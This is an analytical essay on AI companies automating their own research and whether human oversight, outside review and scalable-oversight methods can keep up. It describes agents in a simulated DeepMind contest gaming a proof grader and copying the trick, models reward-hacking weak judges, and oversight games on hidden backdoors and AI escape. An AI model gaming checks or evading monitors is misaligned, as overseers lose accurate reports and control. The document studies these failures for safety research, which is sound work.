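Training time is harder to remove, since a new model cannot help with research until it exists. Eth and Davidson point out that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its training runs. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, then any number of runs fits into 20 months. At 75%, they fit into eight months. Gains used this way can't also go into better models, so the loop needs a higher r to keep accelerating. Burtsev finds a related limit. However fast the research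 goes, each cycle can multiply a gain by at most the reproduction number. If that number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, a gain can grow by at most half every six months.

Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expects many kinds of friction to weaken the feedback loop. On this view, models become central to AI development, but adding more agents and compute brings more repetition and waste, so progress is closer to linear than exponential. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but the best researchers make many ideas work together and must avoid damaging abilities that the test does not cover.

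Lambert also invokes the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought that intelligence would become harder to improve as people understood it better. The supporting evidence is that patents per person peaked in the late nineteenth century, which has very little bearing on AI research. Lambert's argument about single numbers is stronger. Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their model, in which AI produces a "growth spurt" and then stalls. If the low-level code that runs on the chips already achieves 50% of its possible efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency, and further progress then depends on parts of the system where AI may help less. They think it plausible that AI will improve quickly at tasks that are easy to check, such as optimising code, before it improves as quickly at anything else.

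Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the main reply to this in *Automating AI Research* in May 2026. He thinks AI can't yet invent radically new ideas, but he and the company both expect routine engineering to be enough for most progress. If so, AI could improve itself without great originality, though more slowly than with it.

Events since March have also gone against those who expected little acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can't tell how hard METR looked or what it ruled out. The finding counts against the idea that friction is already cancelling the gains. It counts less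 against Lambert's prediction that friction will build up, because that could still happen after a very fast year.

### When full automation might come

Forecasts of full automation span about five years. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. Clark sees a more than 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028, and expects someone to demonstrate this with a smaller model first. A simple model by Thomas Kwa in METR's *Notes* for February 2026 gives the latest date, predicting 99% automation in about 2032. It predates METR's assessment of Anthropic by nine months.

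In August 2025, according to Cunningham and colleagues, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) whether the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both figures look low now that one company has come much of the way to tripling in a year, though one company's progress is not the whole field's. But even full automation could arrive in 2027 without the speed-up feeding on itself, if r turned out to be 0.8.

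### What each speed means in calendar time

METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, which is quick for an outside study of a large company. If software efficiency doubles every six months, a study of that length covers less than half a doubling, so its subject changes only moderately before it ends. If r is 1, the doubling time stays at six months. If r is 0.8, doublings slowly get longer, which helps reviewers keep up. If r is 1.2, doublings become shorter than eleven weeks after nearly three years, and if r is 2, they do so after about 13 months.

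The first doubling may take less than six months, however. Full automation would add a very large number of AI researchers at once, and Eth and Davidson use a first doubling of one month as an illustration. Even if r were only 0.7, the next doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software would become about 30 times as efficient in under a year. An eleven-week study that began on the first day would end after the second doubling. If r were 3, the doublings after the first month would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. By the end of the same study, the software in use would be more than 30 times as efficient as the software the reviewers had set out to study.

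## How human understanding falls behind

People can lose track of AI development well before it becomes self-sustaining. If a company's pace of progress doubles, its reviewers have twice as much change to follow each month. The AI systems behind that change also make it easier to follow in some ways and harder in others.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues sort these effects using three quantities. Oversight demand is how much oversight the research process needs, oversight capacity is how much people could provide with their expertise, time and tools, and oversight achieved is how much they actually provide. The oversight gap is oversight demand minus oversight achieved.

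Suppose a company's research needs 100 hours of careful review a week. The staff could do 80 hours, but they do only 50 because a deadline is close, which leaves a gap of 50 hours. Managers could recover 30 of those hours by letting the deadline slip, but they would need more reviewers or better tools for the other 20. Nobody can measure real oversight this precisely. Chan and colleagues ask only what makes the gap wider or narrower. They don't try to say how much oversight a company needs, because people disagree about how much delay and expense it is worth.

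### More to read

AI agents work faster than people, so they produce more code, experiments and decisions for someone to check. Suppose engineers used to read all the code, which took each of them five hours a week. If output rises eightfold, reading it all would take each engineer 40 hours, the whole working week. If they still have only five hours for reading, they can read an eighth of it.

How much this matters depends on whether the fault is repeated. If engineers choose what to read at random, a single bad change has a seven in eight chance of going unread. But if an agent makes the same mistake in 20 separate changes, the chance that all 20 go unread is (7/8)^20, or about 7%. Reading a random sample is therefore a good way to find mistakes that an agent repeats, but a poor way to find a single harmful edit to the training data. Engineers can improve the odds by reading the most important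 changes first, but only if they can identify those changes before reading them.

Merged code per engineer at Anthropic has also risen eightfold. That figure overstates the gain in productivity, but it may be a fair guide to the extra reading, since reviewers have to read padded code too. Staff there also come up with far more ideas and tools than they can pursue. The bottleneck in human review is mildly reassuring because it means the company still holds some work until a person has reviewed it, and the oversight gap widens when the company stops waiting for that review.

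Human reviewers were already missing faults, including the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught about a third of those bugs, according to a retrospective analysis. That analysis is a poor basis for comparing people with Claude, though, because it covers only bugs that people had missed and leaves out those they caught before an incident could occur.

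Public code provides some evidence of how people respond to the extra volume. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examines open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output nearly tripled. People still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, much as before. But their comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early 2024 rate, and to 36% for changes with detectable AI use.

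People produced nearly three times as much code and received somewhat under half as many comments per line, so the total number of comments was about the same as before, or slightly higher. This is roughly what we would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention to spread over more code. The estimate is rough because it combines a median across contributors with a rate pooled across changes. Reviewers may also have left fewer comments per line because the code had fewer faults, or because AI tools had already fixed the minor ones. Still, anyone who checked only whether a review had taken place would have seen little change.

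### Less first-hand knowledge

Extra reading time is of limited use to a reviewer who can't understand the work. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI research might rely on new mathematics, or contain errors that are harder for people to notice. *Comprehension Audits* predicts that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does. That seems right for code, since an expert with enough time could still understand most of it.

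The supply of experts may shrink, though. Engineers learn which parts of a training program are fragile by writing and repairing it, and they may not learn this from reading summaries alone. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Using AI impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, which are skills reviewers need, and it didn't save significant time on average. Because the participants were learning something new, the results may apply more to future reviewers than to today's experts.

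Anthropic says its engineers usually begin with tasks such as fixing a broken export button and gradually gain responsibility, with the most senior deciding what a team should build next quarter. Claude can now do much of the early work from which today's senior staff learned the job. People also learn less about what their colleagues are working on, because asking Claude for help with small things is quicker than asking each other. One employee recalled that each of these favours between colleagues used to create "a little mutual awareness".

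Another Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". At OpenAI, the researcher Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A pseudonymous colleague, roon, says staff have to ask one copy of the model Astra to read what another has produced, whereas people were still reading the code about one model generation ago. A few remarks can't establish how common this is, but they come from inside the companies where losing this understanding would matter most.

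Automation could also lead companies to employ fewer researchers. That would leave fewer people to do the reviewing, and a handful of them might make decisions about dangerous capabilities with few checks on them. This may not happen soon. Chan and colleagues note that human labour may become more valuable as AI improves, as long as some essential tasks still need a person, so headcount could even rise.

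Even a fully staffed company may give agents instructions and then not watch what they do. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, has described AI adoption as a series of steps. At step 4, hundreds or thousands of agents are running, Claude has started most of them, and people "monitor by exception", which means they look when something raises an alarm. Cherny puts Anthropic at step 3 and says it is pushing toward step 4.

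According to Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026), some 30,000 agents were working at once in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automated monitors checked their actions in advance, and people supervised the work. If there were a thousand supervisors, each would oversee 30 agents and have 16 minutes for each one in an eight-hour day.

### What could narrow the gap

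AI also gives people more time to review. Suppose the engineer who spent five hours a week reading code had spent another 20 writing it. If AI takes over all of the writing, she can read for 25 hours and get through about 63% of the eightfold output instead of 12.5%. If output doubles again, her share falls to 31%. The gain also depends on whether her employer lets her spend the freed time on review. Chan and colleagues point out that people could instead use it to make AI more capable, which would add to the demand for oversight.

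Agents are easier to watch than people in some ways. They leave detailed logs and written reasoning, whereas a human researcher may abandon an idea without recording why. A company can also monitor agents continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with human staff. But agents produce far too many records for people to read unaided, so most of this advantage depends on AI tools to read them.

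The need for oversight would also fall if AI made fewer mistakes than people. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good. Staff also correct Claude or take over from it less often than they did a year ago. Anthropic treats this as evidence that the code works. It may well be, but staff would also make fewer corrections if they had stopped looking closely.

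The total number of errors may rise even if the code gets better. With eight times as much code and half as many errors per line, there are four times as many errors. The error rate would have to fall to an eighth to keep the total constant. Each error could also matter more, because when progress is fast, a single decision to train a new model may produce a larger jump in capability.

The gap seems more likely to widen than to narrow unless companies act. Automation increases output and reduces people's practice almost by default, whereas extra reviewing happens only if somebody decides to pay for it.

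### The simulated conference

Human understanding can fall behind even when agents keep good records and some of them report the problem themselves. Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* describes one such case. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, the researchers set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical problems, ranging from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures. An automatic grader checked the proofs, and the instructions forbade cheating. Agents could post on a public board, message each other privately and read every accepted solution in a shared library.

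In the first 57 minutes the agents correctly solved 37 problems. Then one of them discovered that it could get the grader to accept worthless proofs by redefining some of the notation. Once accepted, these proofs went into the library, where other agents found them and copied the trick. Within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

Nine agents cheated readily, and another five hesitated but then joined in, partly because honest work was losing to cheating. Twenty-four refused and objected. Some filed bug reports, and several proposed technical fixes. The other 62 never noticed. The organisers had provided a private channel for complaints, but nobody read the complaints until afterwards.

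The agents had been solving a problem about every 92 seconds. After the cheating began, they appeared to solve one every 48 seconds. Anyone watching the number of solved problems would have been impressed to see the rate nearly double, although cheating was replacing real progress.

Being able to read more complaints would have made little difference here, because a single one contained the essential information. The organisers needed to see it in time. The agent found the trick at 12:15, and the last problem fell at about 12:42. Someone who checked the complaints every hour on the hour would have found nothing wrong at noon and the contest over at one. Checking every ten minutes might have been enough.

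This was an isolated experiment that the organisers could safely let run, so we can't infer from it how quickly attentive staff would have responded. It does show how quickly a fault can spread among agents that learn from each other's work. The agents that objected had no way to dispute a result or remove a false proof from the library. DeepMind's researchers recommend giving agents these powers, along with communication channels that people can audit.

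### Work that needs serial time

A company short of reviewers can hire more, and eight times as many competent reviewers could read eight times as much code in the same week. But some work needs serial time, meaning calendar time that extra workers cannot reduce.

If AI progress doubles in pace, an eleven-week study like METR's at Anthropic will span what used to be 22 weeks of progress. At ten times the old pace, which is hypothetical and well above METR's estimate, it would span what used to be 110 weeks, or more than two years. To span only 11 weeks' worth at that pace, the study would have to finish in about eight days.

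This kind of delay has already affected outside review. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report covered the company's models as of July 15 but came out on November 5. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from these models had been low, but the public learned 16 weeks late that the models might have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. At double the old pace of AI progress, 16 weeks brings as much change as 32 weeks did before.

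A larger team could have worked faster, up to a point. METR's small team put in about 27 person-weeks. If the work could be divided perfectly, 27 people could do it in a week. But if three of the eleven weeks went on things that extra people couldn't speed up, such as learning how the company works and waiting for answers, a team of 25 would need 3.8 weeks. Increasing the team to 250 would save only another five days.

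Running many copies of a model at once shortens some long trials but not others. If a fault appears once in a million tasks, a thousand copies can each do a thousand tasks and probably find it quickly. But if it appears only after an agent has spent six months on one project, or after staff have had that long to come to depend on the agent, the trial takes six months however many copies run. If AI were progressing at ten times the old pace, the result would arrive after what used to be five years of progress.

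Replication has to happen in sequence, because a second team can't check a result until the first team has produced it. People can prepare for a decision separately, but to deliberate they have to hear each other's arguments and respond. As Anthropic points out, more intelligence can't bring forward an election scheduled by a constitution, or reveal what a drug does over decades of use. *Comprehension Audits* suggests that two months is a reasonable time for colleagues to relearn an important system after its expert leaves. If progress is ten times faster, 20 months' worth of it will happen in that time.

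Serial time also slows AI development itself. When researchers need the result of a long experiment before they can continue, reviewers get some time to catch up. But development doesn't usually depend on an outside review or a long safety trial in this way, so a company can continue without the results.

People under pressure may also rush work that ought to be slow. Chan and colleagues worry that companies might make careless decisions and that governments might rush into restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce. But they also think that rapid progress might spur policymakers to act, and that AI forecasting could help institutions adapt.

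### Managers who do not know the details

One might object that people already oversee work they don't understand in detail. A hospital director may be unable to perform surgery, and few airline executives could repair an engine. They set goals, appoint capable people and check the results. Perhaps people could manage AI researchers the same way.

This is partly right, since nobody needs to understand everything. Even *Comprehension Audits*, which proposes that independent auditors question staff about their work, requires only that at least one of the people responsible for each important part of a project be able to explain it. No one person has to know the whole project, or explain a model's inner workings beyond what the industry understands.

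A hospital usually meets that standard, because the surgeons understand surgery even if the director does not. If AI systems both do the research and review it, there may be no person who understands it. The director can also judge surgeons by their training and years of results. An AI agent can build a record too, but that record is weaker evidence about the model that replaces it.

Results may also arrive too late to help much. A hospital can learn something about an operation fairly soon from how the patient recovers, but a flaw in training data may have no noticeable effect until the company has trained a model on it. People may never detect the flaw, and if they find it after training, they have to train the model again to remove it.

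The simulated conference is a fairly direct test of the objection. Dion Hinchcliffe, who wrote Frontier's account of it, says the organisers' arrangements resembled what a company's board might once have accepted. They included a monitor, a channel for complaints and a record from which people could later reconstruct events. Many of the agents refused to cheat and reported those that did, as good employees should. The arrangements would have suited human mathematicians, but the agents spread a trick and used up 34 problems in 27 minutes, which humans could hardly have done.

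Ordinary management relies on a limit to how much can go wrong between checks. A manager who meets her team every Monday risks a week of misdirected work. If the team becomes ten times as fast, she risks what used to be ten weeks of it. She can meet more often or require approval before certain actions, but both use human time, which is already short.

Managing by results is still reasonable for much of the work in an AI company. If an agent writes a faulty charting tool, somebody will probably notice and have it fixed the next day. This approach is much riskier for changes to a model's training data or the tests it must pass, because a fault there can affect the next model before anyone sees a bad result.

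## Using AI systems to check other AI systems

AI systems can read code as fast as they write it, so they could help make up for a shortage of human reviewers by checking one another. Anthropic already has Claude review code that Claude wrote. But this approach depends on checking work being easier than producing it. If only an equally capable system could check a new model, people would have the same trouble knowing whether to trust the checker.

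Checking work is often easier than producing it. A school timetable may take days to make, but anyone can confirm in a few minutes that no teacher has to be in two rooms at once. The requirements are few, and everybody agrees on them.

Checking is harder when the requirement covers everything a system might do. A reviewer can show that a program has a bug by finding one input on which it fails, but to show that it has no bugs she must rule out failure on every input, which can take more work than writing the program did. Checking is also harder when people disagree about what counts as good, or when results take a long time to appear. In AI research, it is fairly easy to check how fast a training script runs, but much harder to check whether a new mix of training data will leave the next model honest.

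### What a proof checker guarantees

Automated checking works best in mathematics. On October 18, 2026, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that by the following day OpenAI had a version of the proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

A Lean proof breaks the argument into very small steps, and a program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. Checking requires no mathematical insight, and the rules are the same whoever wrote the proof, so a valid proof from a dishonest model is as good as one from an honest mathematician. Overseers would like to be able to check other AI work this way.

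Translating ordinary proofs into a form that a computer can check used to be so slow that few people bothered. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in September 2026 a swarm of Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in about 13 million lines of code, and that by November they could do it in 30 hours. It also reports that the startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof tens of thousands of pages long that no human had fully understood, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process.

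Much of the new mathematics still lacks this protection. Only about a third of the hundreds of results that OpenAI announced on October 6 came with formal proofs. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the company's warning that some of the others "could have issues".

A Lean certificate leaves people with much less to read. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, anyone checking the translation in one release has to read twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. Lean guarantees that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to read each statement and judge whether it means what they think it means.

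In December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture with a single counterexample. Lean accepted the proof for that one sphere, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The six accompanying manuscripts make broader claims that the certificate does not cover, including that infinitely many such spheres exist. At DeepMind's simulated conference, the agents that cheated had relied on a similar mismatch between what the grader checked and what the organisers meant it to check.

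A certificate doesn't provide understanding either. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

A company that wanted the same kind of certificate for the claim "this model is safe" would first need a formal statement of the claim. Some narrow claims can be stated formally, such as that a rewritten piece of training code gives the same output as the original, or that a program never writes to files outside its own folder. But safety depends on what a model will do in situations that nobody has listed, and on how its actions will affect people, whom no set of axioms describes. For example, the same answer about chemistry may help a student or a poisoner. Even with an agreed definition, the proof would have to start from the model's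 parameters, a vast collection of numbers whose workings researchers only partly understand.

Proof can therefore protect parts of the research process, and companies could use much more of it than they do now. Deciding whether to trust the finished model still requires other methods.

### Debate

Those methods are called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported an encouraging early result. In its experiments, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better on hard questions than either people or the assistant alone.

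In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge, human or AI, decides who is right. Irving has used the example of Lyndon Johnson to illustrate the value of an opponent. As Senate majority leader, Johnson watched senators come and go and called votes when the numbers favoured him. In a June 2026 interview for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, Irving told Tom Reed that an equally skilled rival could have pointed out the trick and got the rule changed.

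An opponent can also save the judge a lot of reading. If an argument has a million steps and one is false, the opponent can say which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and after 20 rounds the judge has a single step to check. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites the formal version of this idea. If both sides play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes problems far too hard for the judge to solve alone.

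Debate assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling it convincingly. But real debaters do not play perfectly, and the assumption fails if a long argument contains a flaw that the honest debater can't locate. Theorists call these obfuscated arguments and have developed variants of debate that handle them under certain conditions. The two debaters might also cooperate to deceive the judge.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on unfamiliar scientific topics. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one. About half of the human judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading the debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy stayed at about 50%, the same as guessing.

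Debate helped, but people still chose wrongly more than 40% of the time. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. When judges rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, they were right 75% of the time. A company could act on such high-confidence verdicts and look more closely at the rest, which made up almost three quarters of the total.

The results for AI judges were mixed. With no beliefs planted beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. This is a problem for any plan to oversee a whole company's research through debate, because people could judge only a tiny fraction of the cases and AI judges would have to handle the rest.

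### Critique, and critique of critiques

In a simpler arrangement, one model proposes an answer, a second model criticises it, and the judge decides. This assumes that the critic can find faults the judge would miss, and that the judge can check a fault once the critic has pointed it out.

In practice, it matters both whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right from wrong and whether the judge tests what the critic says. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. In three of five pairings, a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, on a measure that counts right and wrong answers equally, mostly because the judge endorsed fewer wrong answers. The critic didn't help in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the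 judge at telling right from wrong and the judge tended to repeat its opinion without testing it. Five pairings is a small sample, but a developer could measure both conditions before relying on a critic.

Critics matter even more when the judge's verdicts determine what a model learns. A model in training gets a reward when the judge approves, so it gradually learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), using mathematics problems whose answers they withheld from training. With a weak judge and no critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy fell. Adding a critic, rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, kept the judge reliable for much longer.

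The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the steadier accuracy more valuable than the extra two points. A company working on questions without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so it can't stop training at that point.

In early trials, however, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. The researchers fixed this with a limit of up to 150 words, which also stopped the critic from explaining complicated faults. They could tell that the fix worked because they had the right answers to compare against, which nobody would have for a question such as whether a model is hiding something.

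If a critique is too hard to judge, another model can critique it. *How AI can monitor itself* (Gülen, 2025) describes a proposal by Wen and colleagues to repeat this several times. A model answers, it or other models criticise the answer, and a further round assesses those critiques. A person then judges only the last round, on the assumption that each level is easier to assess than the one below. When people wrote the critiques, accuracy rose and effort fell at higher levels. People could also usefully oversee AI by judging its critiques when it was better than they were at the original task. But AI systems working without people did not improve consistently over several levels.

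Other evidence on extra rounds is mixed. Elasky and colleagues found that letting the two sides answer each other produced no measurable improvement over a single critique. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, an extra round made up for a weaker judge. Neither result addresses faults that no critic raises at the first level, since a person who sees only the later rounds has no way to learn of them.

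### Weaker models supervising stronger ones

Developers can also train a strong model directly on a weaker model's judgements. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that researchers studying weak-to-strong generalisation investigate whether the strong model can then outperform its supervisor. In a related proposal, recursive reward modelling, models that have learned to predict human preferences help train more capable models, which then help train even more capable ones.

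A strong model could learn more than its weak supervisor knows, assuming the strong model already has the ability and the supervisor only has to indicate which ability to use. This works best if the supervisor's mistakes are random. If a weak model labels answers as honest or dishonest and gets a random one in ten wrong, honesty is still the simplest rule that fits most of the labels. But if the supervisor always labels flattering answers as honest, the rule that fits best is to flatter.

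In an experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a model trained only on a judge's verdicts reached 72.6% on the test problems, while the judge could solve only 66.7% itself. With further training, the model got worse as it learned the judge's systematic errors.

### When the gap grows

A 2024 study by Kenton and other colleagues found that weak judges can oversee strong models in some settings but, as *The Oversight Game* summarises it, fail when the gap in ability is too large. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how success depends on that gap. They had language models play games in which one side tries to get past the other's oversight, and rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. If an overseer's rating in a game is D points below its opponent's, its chance of winning is

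1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

which comes to 50% for equal ratings and about 9% at 400 points. Engels and colleagues gave each model separate ratings for its play on each side of each game, and compared these with its rating on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points more capable in general, allowing intermediate models to bridge the gap wherever that helped.

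| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true side of an argument | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault that another model hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI's escape in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best, but a judge guessing at random would succeed half the time. Success falls further in the other games as the capability gap grows. The games also differed in which side gained more from extra capability, which matters for designing oversight. In debate, more capable models were better judges but hardly any better at deceiving, while in Backdoor Code, extra capability helped the side hiding the fault more than the side looking for it.

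These percentages aren't odds for today's companies, because the models are from 2025 or earlier, the games are simple, and the opponents were instructed to misbehave. The 2026 experiments also suggest that a single measure of general ability isn't enough to predict success. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, success depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at the particular task, and the judge's raw ability did not predict success. In Carro and colleagues' study, the gap was widest for people and small open models, yet debate helped the people but not the small models.

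### Ten links in a chain

If one overseer can't manage a large gap in capability, perhaps several can manage it in stages. People check the first model, which then helps check a slightly better second model, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight and give a formula for when it works.

Adding intermediate models between an overseer and a more able system helps if the rules of the oversight game favour the overseer enough, and otherwise makes failure more likely. Suppose each point of general ability is worth one point in the game, and the overseer beats an equally able opponent 99% of the time. It then beats an opponent 400 points more able 91% of the time. With an intermediate model halfway between them, each of the two steps succeeds 97% of the time, and both succeed 94% of the time. If the game favours neither side, a single 400-point step succeeds 9% of the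 time, and two 200-point steps both succeed only 6% of the time.

When each generation of AI checks the next, the chain of checks becomes less reliable as it gets longer, even if each link is strong. If each link independently has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that ten links all hold is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With 14 links, it falls below 50%. For a 95% chance that all ten links hold, each would need about a 99.5% chance of holding.

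Real links would not be independent, since every generation would probably use similar methods and data. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the company's oversight method is sound and each link has a 99% chance of holding, and a 10% chance that the method has a deep flaw and each link has only a 59% chance. The average link still holds 95% of the time, but the chance that all ten hold rises to 81%, because failures are concentrated in the case where the method is flawed. If it is flawed, the chain is almost certain to break, and the later checkers may well report that all is fine because they have the same flaw as the earlier ones.

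The harm from shared errors is more straightforward when several checkers examine the same model. Three checkers that each miss 20% of faults would together miss only 0.8% if their errors were independent. If half of what each one misses is a blind spot all three share, they would together miss about 10%, and adding more checkers of the same kind would barely help.

Carro and colleagues found signs of this in panels of AI judges, some of which they had given false beliefs. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels drawn from different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but did not help panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies. In three-judge panels of copies, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while one with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. A company that wants an independent second opinion should probably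 get it from a differently trained model, though models from different developers may still share some blind spots.

### Drift and correction

Even if every model passes its predecessor's inspection, each could be slightly less faithful to its developers' intentions than the last. A model that tends to overstate its results may not flag a successor that does so a little more. After ten generations the total change could be large, although no single step looked alarming.

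A more capable model may enlarge the errors it inherits, but it may also be better at finding its predecessor's faults. Whether errors build up depends on which effect is stronger. Suppose each generation introduces one new unit of error. If inherited errors are neither removed nor enlarged, there are 10 units after ten generations. If each generation first removes a fifth of the errors it inherits, the total never exceeds 5. If each generation instead enlarges them by a fifth, the total reaches about 26 after ten generations.

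Nobody has measured which of these is closest to the truth for alignment. Engels and colleagues treat the links as independent, but acknowledge that dependence between them could either compound errors or reduce them. Mathematics provides a clear case of correction, since AI systems found those 96 errors in papers that human experts had written and reviewed. But those systems had Lean as a fixed external standard. A model that has inherited a distorted idea of honesty may use it to judge its successor, and being more capable won't make it notice the distortion.

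Correction therefore seems to need something that does not change with the models, such as people's own judgement, tests with known answers, or an early model that the company trusts and keeps unchanged. But because all of these stay fixed, the gap between them and the newest model widens, which is the weakness that Engels and colleagues measured.

### The plan the companies have

According to Irving, the leading companies intend to use this kind of chain as part of their approach to superintelligence. Irving cofounded the research nonprofit Resolution, and was previously a safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. In the interview with Reed, Irving described the strategy of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as a mixture of character training, scalable oversight and a lot of monitoring. The companies try to give models generally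 good dispositions, have them supervise themselves during training so that supervision keeps pace with ability, and watch closely for bad behaviour in order to stop it.

"I think that could work," Irving said, but added that nobody has a strong argument that it will. He expects a "phase shift" when models pass human level, and all the existing evidence comes from before that point. If he is right, a success rate of 95% on the links so far would say little about the link that crosses it, because until then people could still find out independently whether the check had worked. (Some of the earlier evidence may also be too favourable, since a model that recognises a test can behave better in it.)

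Irving and Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, have disagreed about this since they worked together at OpenAI. According to Irving, Amodei expected around 2018 that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would generalise to good behaviour as it grew. Irving doubts this partly because of his experience with DeepMind's Sparrow model in about 2022. Sparrow had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions, but when the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

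Irving grants that generalisation may improve as models do, and a failure like Sparrow's is easy to see and to fix with more training. If an experiment meant to make a model more capable produces a weak one, the developers notice and try again, but he worries that a serious enough alignment failure may leave them unable to do so.

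## Whether AI can do the safety research in time

Several AI companies plan to have AI do much of the safety research as well. OpenAI announced an early version of this plan in 2023, when it formed a "Superalignment" team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. AXRP's *24* (2023), an interview with Leike, describes the team's goal of solving alignment for superintelligent AI within four years. The team would first build a trustworthy human-level AI researcher and then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

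Leike, now at Anthropic, still favours this approach. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he argues that people only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than having to align a superintelligence themselves. Because the model would work at human level in their own field, they should be able to understand its work. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) adds that automating this research becomes more important as AI begins to build itself, so that safety research can keep pace.

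### The condition for keeping pace

The plan works only if knowledge of how to make AI safe grows at least as fast as the need for it. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) argued that models were becoming better aligned as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

Suppose a safety team needs 12 months to prepare for each new generation of models, and one arrives every 12 months. Half of the work is easy to score, such as reducing how often a model flatters users on a standard test. The other half is hard to score, such as deciding whether that test would catch a model that flatters people only when a lot depends on it. If AI makes the easily scored half ten times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the team needs 0.6 months for the first half and six for the second, or 6.6 months in total.

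If AI has also doubled the pace of development, the next generation arrives after six months and the team is slightly late. If AI has quadrupled the pace, it arrives after three months, with 60% of the hard half of the safety work undone. After a year at that pace, the team has finished all of the easily scored work on time but is more than 14 months behind on the rest.

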